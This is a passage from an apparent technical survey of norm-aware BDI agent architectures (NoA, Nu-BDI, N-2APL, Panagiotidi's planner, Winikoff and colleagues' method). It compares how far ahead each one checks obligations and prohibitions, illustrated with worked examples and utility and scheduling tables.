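Hübner and colleagues classify such agents by how far ahead they check. In the action class, the agent checks the action it is about to perform. In the plan class, it checks a plan before selecting it. In the goal class, it commits to a goal only after checking all the plans it will select to reach that goal. They place their own agent in the goal class and report finding no other work in it.

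How much these checks differ depends on how the developer has divided the route into plans. Suppose an agent in the seven-place example prefers the short route under the original ban. Its library has either a separate plan for each move or a single plan that lists all three moves:

| What the agent checks at S | Result with one plan per move | Result with one plan for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | no violation | no violation |
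| Next plan | no violation | violation at Z2 |
| Whole pursuit of the goal | violation at Z2 | violation at Z2 |

### Checking the next action

NoA, an agent architecture by Kollingbaum and Norman, belongs to the action class. It combines a language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions with a programming language for agents that reason about them. A NoA agent chooses among what its creators call plans, but Hübner and colleagues count each plan as a single action. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues write in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that NoA's creators illustrated it with simple blocksworld examples and reported no tests.

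An agent that checks only its next action moves from S to Z1, where it has no lawful option. On two-way roads it could turn back, but if the closed section came 40 moves after the last junction, the agent would have to retrace those 40 moves. However, the check takes very little computation.

### Checking the next plan

Nu-BDI, an extension of the BDI model, checks a whole plan before the agent adopts it. Its two versions look ahead in different ways.

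*Nu-BDI*, by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes the 2012 version, which marks the steps of each plan with restrictions taken from the norms in force. For example, if norms forbid evacuating people to areas 3 and 6, the step `evacuate(X, Y)` gets the restrictions Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6. The agent can still use the plan with another destination. An earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck was coarser, because its norms could refer only to one exact instance of a plan or to all its instances.

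Marking the library takes time proportional to the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan, and the number of norms in force. With 50 plans of up to ten steps and 20 norms, the agent makes at most 10,000 checks. The number stays low because the agent never considers combinations of plans.

The published rule for prohibitions contains a mistake. It negates each restriction and requires all the negations to hold. A ban on evacuating people to areas 3 to 6 becomes "Y < 3 and Y > 6", which no area satisfies, so the agent would reject every destination. An implementer has to replace "and" with "or".

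In the 2015 version, the agent simulates the plan. It applies each action to a copy of its beliefs, updates the norms after each one, and counts the norms that the plan violates and fulfils. It then selects the plan with the highest utility:

utility = base utility + (fulfilments × fulfilment weight) − (violations × violation weight)

In the paper's example, flooding threatens area 1. The agent's plan is to isolate the area, evacuate its people to another area, and deploy emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from areas 2 to 4. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the six possible versions of the plan compare as follows:

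| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Ban on unsafe area | Duty to deploy from nearby | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and deploys from area 4. Evacuating people to area 2 becomes forbidden only after the plan's first action. The simulation detects this ban, but the 2012 version would miss it because it takes restrictions only from norms already in force when the agent selects a plan.

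All norms share the same two weights, so a trivial violation lowers the utility as much as a serious one.

Unlike the other agents, Nu-BDI also doesn't apply a norm to the state that brings it into force, since the agent may have had no control over that state. On the short route, the ban begins as the agent arrives at Z2, and by the next step the agent has reached G. Nu-BDI therefore detects no violation, even with a single plan for the whole route. To reproduce the original ban, the modeller has to activate it at clock 1.

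Even with that correction, Nu-BDI misses the violation if each plan contains one move followed by the goal of reaching G again, because its published algorithm simulates only the actions in a plan and skips the subgoals. On a long route made of many small plans, it looks no further ahead than an agent that checks single actions.

### Did an earlier agent check whole goals?

NBDI, an architecture by dos Santos Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, resembles a goal-class agent in comparing norms with goals, but it compares only the forbidden state with the state the agent wants to reach. Hübner and colleagues give the example of a ban on being at position (10, 20) and a goal of being at (40, 50). NBDI finds no conflict and accepts both, even if the agent's route runs through the forbidden position. It can detect that problem only later, when it evaluates plans.

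The 2015 version of Nu-BDI is a stronger counterexample, because its formal definitions go further than its algorithm. Meneguzzi and colleagues define the result of a plan recursively, expanding each subgoal into the plan that the agent would select for it in the predicted state, until only actions remain. A plan violates a prohibition if the forbidden action or state occurs anywhere in the resulting sequence while the prohibition is in force. For an agent with one plan per move, the sequence extends to G. This expansion is very close to the linear simulation that Hübner and colleagues published in 2026.

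The definition doesn't, however, test whether the agent reaches its goal, and if no plan applies to a subgoal, it inserts an action that does nothing and moves on to the next step. Hübner and colleagues cite only the 2012 paper, which has no such definition. Their claim is therefore a fair description of Nu-BDI's algorithms, but the idea of checking every plan the agent will select had been in print for eleven years.

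### Weighing several goals against deadlines

All these checks concern one goal at a time. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) considers an agent whose goals and obligations compete for its time. The paper's language, N-2APL, extends 2APL, a language for BDI agents.

The agent receives an obligation as a message with a deadline and a sanction. It adopts the obligation as a goal, and the goal's priority depends on how important it is to avoid the sanction. A prohibition also carries a sanction. Each plan in the library has a fixed duration that the agent knows in advance. Some plans are atomic, meaning they can't overlap with other atomic plans, for example because a task needs the agent's full attention. The others can run in parallel.

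A higher-priority item outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. Minor violations therefore can't add up to outweigh a serious one, but the agent will accept ten lower-priority sanctions to avoid a single higher-priority one that is only slightly worse.

To build a schedule, the agent goes through its plans from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. It drops the plan if the plan's effects include a prohibited state and avoiding the sanction has a higher priority than the plan.
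2. If the plan can run in parallel with others, the agent keeps it as long as it can finish by its own deadline.
3. If the plan is atomic, the agent inserts it among the other atomic plans in order of deadline, and keeps it only if they all still finish on time.

Alechina and colleagues use the example of an academic who has promised to review papers and then has a family emergency. Suppose it is noon, all three tasks are atomic, and the second paper is for the more important conference:

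| Task, in order of priority | Hours needed | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 2 | 3 pm | noon to 2 pm |
| Second paper | 3 | 6 pm | 2 pm to 5 pm |
| First paper | 2 | 5 pm | dropped |

The first paper has an earlier deadline than the second, so including it would delay the second until 7 pm. The agent drops the first paper and accepts the sanction.

Scheduling takes time quadratic in the number of plans. For 30 plans, that is on the order of 900 steps, while trying every subset would mean considering more than a billion subsets. The schedule isn't always the best one. If a plan conflicts with two others of the same priority, the agent may keep that plan and drop the other two. Finding the best set of plans is NP-complete.

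Alechina and colleagues prove that several natural extensions to N-2APL would make scheduling intractable or prevent the agent from guaranteeing a rational schedule, as they define it. These extensions include prohibitions with real-time deadlines and atomic sections inside a longer plan. N-2APL therefore leaves out norms such as the closure of a traffic zone from five until seven. Its agents also don't take a prohibition into account until they receive a message about it. In the seven-place example, the message about the ban would arrive at clock 2, when the agent was already in Z2.

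The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how the agent performs when it misjudges how long a plan will take. An agent that commits to a tight schedule could miss several deadlines because of one delay.

### Calling a planner from a BDI agent

In 2APL, rules normally select a ready-made plan for each goal. Panagiotidi added her norm-aware planner to the deliberation cycle, the loop in which a 2APL agent decides what to do. Before planning, the system converts the agent's beliefs, goals and belief updates (the rules for how its beliefs change) into the planner's input. Afterwards, it converts the plan into a form that 2APL can execute. It represents each abstract action, which is similar to a procedure in an ordinary program, as a 2APL rule.

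Panagiotidi ran the pizza courier as a 2APL agent in a simulated environment and describes the integration as successful. This supports the claim that a BDI agent can call a norm-aware planner as part of its normal cycle. It doesn't show whether the agent would do better with a planner or a plan library.

This agent's planner considers norms all the way to the goal, so the agent looks as far ahead as the goal class requires. However, it doesn't fit the class as Hübner and colleagues define it, because it generates a plan instead of evaluating the plans it already has. Classifying agents only by how far ahead they look would group both kinds together.

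Shams and colleagues (2015) study an agent whose goals may conflict with one another and with its norms. The agent generates plans, then chooses among them by considering which goals each plan achieves and which norms it breaks. If the only way to satisfy every goal breaks a norm, the agent can consider giving up one goal and keeping the rest. The planners in the seven-place example have a single goal, so they can't make that choice.

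### Turning norms into plans

Most of these agents need a modified platform. In 2026, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, proposed a method that works with existing BDI languages as they are. They want an agent to handle three cases:

1. It complies with a norm by adding steps to its plan.
2. It breaks a norm knowingly, after considering the consequences.
3. It chooses a different plan because of a norm.

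They compare seven earlier approaches and find none that covers all three cases. They credit N-2APL with only the second, which seems a little strict. An N-2APL agent adopts an obligation as a goal with its own plan, so it could buy a ticket if its library contained a plan for doing so. But it schedules that plan alongside its others and cannot insert the purchase at the right point in a journey.

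In Winikoff and colleagues' example, an agent can walk to work, drive, share a ride or take public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a ticket or risk a fine. The developer converts this norm into a small goal with three plans:

- Do nothing, and risk the fine.
- Buy a ticket.
- Do nothing, because the norm doesn't apply to this agent.

The developer then links the plan for taking public transport to the new goal, at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. This takes one line of code in Jason. In other languages, the developer can add the goal to the body of the transport plan.

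Each plan also has a description of its advantages and disadvantages, such as speed, cost and sustainability, which the agent compares using rules. The agent selects a plan only if it prefers no other applicable plan. When it compares ways of getting to work, it counts the consequences of buying or not buying a ticket as part of taking public transport.

The three cases follow from the numbers. Driving has a cost of 2, a ticket costs 1, and the agent puts the expected cost of a fine at 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how willing it is to pay for a public good. If it values sustainability, it behaves as follows:

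| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of violating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | takes public transport and buys a ticket |
| Factor 2 | 2 | 1.5 | takes public transport without a ticket |
| Factor 1, and driving costs less than 1 | 1 | 1.5 | drives |

In the last row, the norm changes which plan the agent chooses. Without the norm, the agent would treat public transport as free and prefer it to driving.

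Winikoff and colleagues evaluated the method on this one scenario. Across six combinations of beliefs and factors, the agent showed all three behaviours. They also worked out several variations of the scenario, such as adding cheaper tickets for concession card holders, which needed few changes to the existing code. They leave a larger system and measurements of running time to future work. The evaluation shows that the encoding produces the intended behaviour, but it doesn't test what happens when dozens of norms interact.

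The method can't directly handle a prohibition on a state, such as being in a closed zone, because the agent would have to look ahead to see which plans lead there. Winikoff and colleagues suggest prohibiting the action that leads to the state instead. For the closed zone, the modeller would have to prohibit the same four actions as the conditional norms of Krzisch and Meneguzzi do.

The strengths of Winikoff and colleagues' method therefore complement those of the 2026 simulating agent, which can foresee entering the zone but can't pay a toll without a plan for paying. Under their method, a toll norm would come with its own payment plan, but the agent couldn't foresee a violation many moves away. The method also has trouble with norms that appear at run time, because someone would have to add the plans for those norms to a running agent. Winikoff and colleagues leave this to future work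 too.

### Simulating first and planning only when necessary

A combined design could use the simulation for ordinary cases and a planner for exceptional ones. The agent would simulate and search its library as the 2026 agent does, but where that agent drops the goal, it would call the planner. Nobody appears to have built the whole design, but most of the parts already exist in separate systems:

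| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Simulate the preferred course under norms | built in Jason by Hübner and colleagues |
| Search the library for a lawful alternative | built in Jason by Hübner and colleagues |
| Generate a plan that takes norms into account | built by Panagiotidi, and by Krzisch and Meneguzzi |
| Call such a planner from a BDI agent | built in 2APL by Panagiotidi |
| Call the planner only when the library search fails | proposed |
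| Break a norm when compliance costs too much | built in planners, N-2APL and Nu-BDI; proposed for the simulating agent |

Connecting these parts would take some work, because the simulating agent uses a simulator and NPL norms, while Panagiotidi's planner uses PDDL. If the two models differ, the planner may return a plan that breaks a norm in the simulator. The agent can guard against this by simulating the new plan before it commits to the goal.

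A new plan would also not be in the library the developer has verified. The developer could limit the planner to a list of approved actions, or require a person to approve each new plan before the agent uses it. Requiring approval works better for a warehouse robot that can wait for an answer than for a taxi in traffic.

The state counts for the seven-place example give a rough idea of how much computation each design needs. The simulation examined 3 states before it found the violation, and a breadth-first planner examined 11. If the library lacks the detour, searching the library adds 6, so the combined design examines 20 states. For the cautious agent, whose first preferences are lawful, the simulation examines 5 states and the planner never runs.

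If every goal took either 5 or 20 states, the combined design would examine fewer states on average than the planner as long as the first simulation succeeded more than 60% of the time. Skipping the library search would reduce the 20 states to 14 and the required success rate to about a third. The agent would then use new plans even when its developer had written a suitable alternative.
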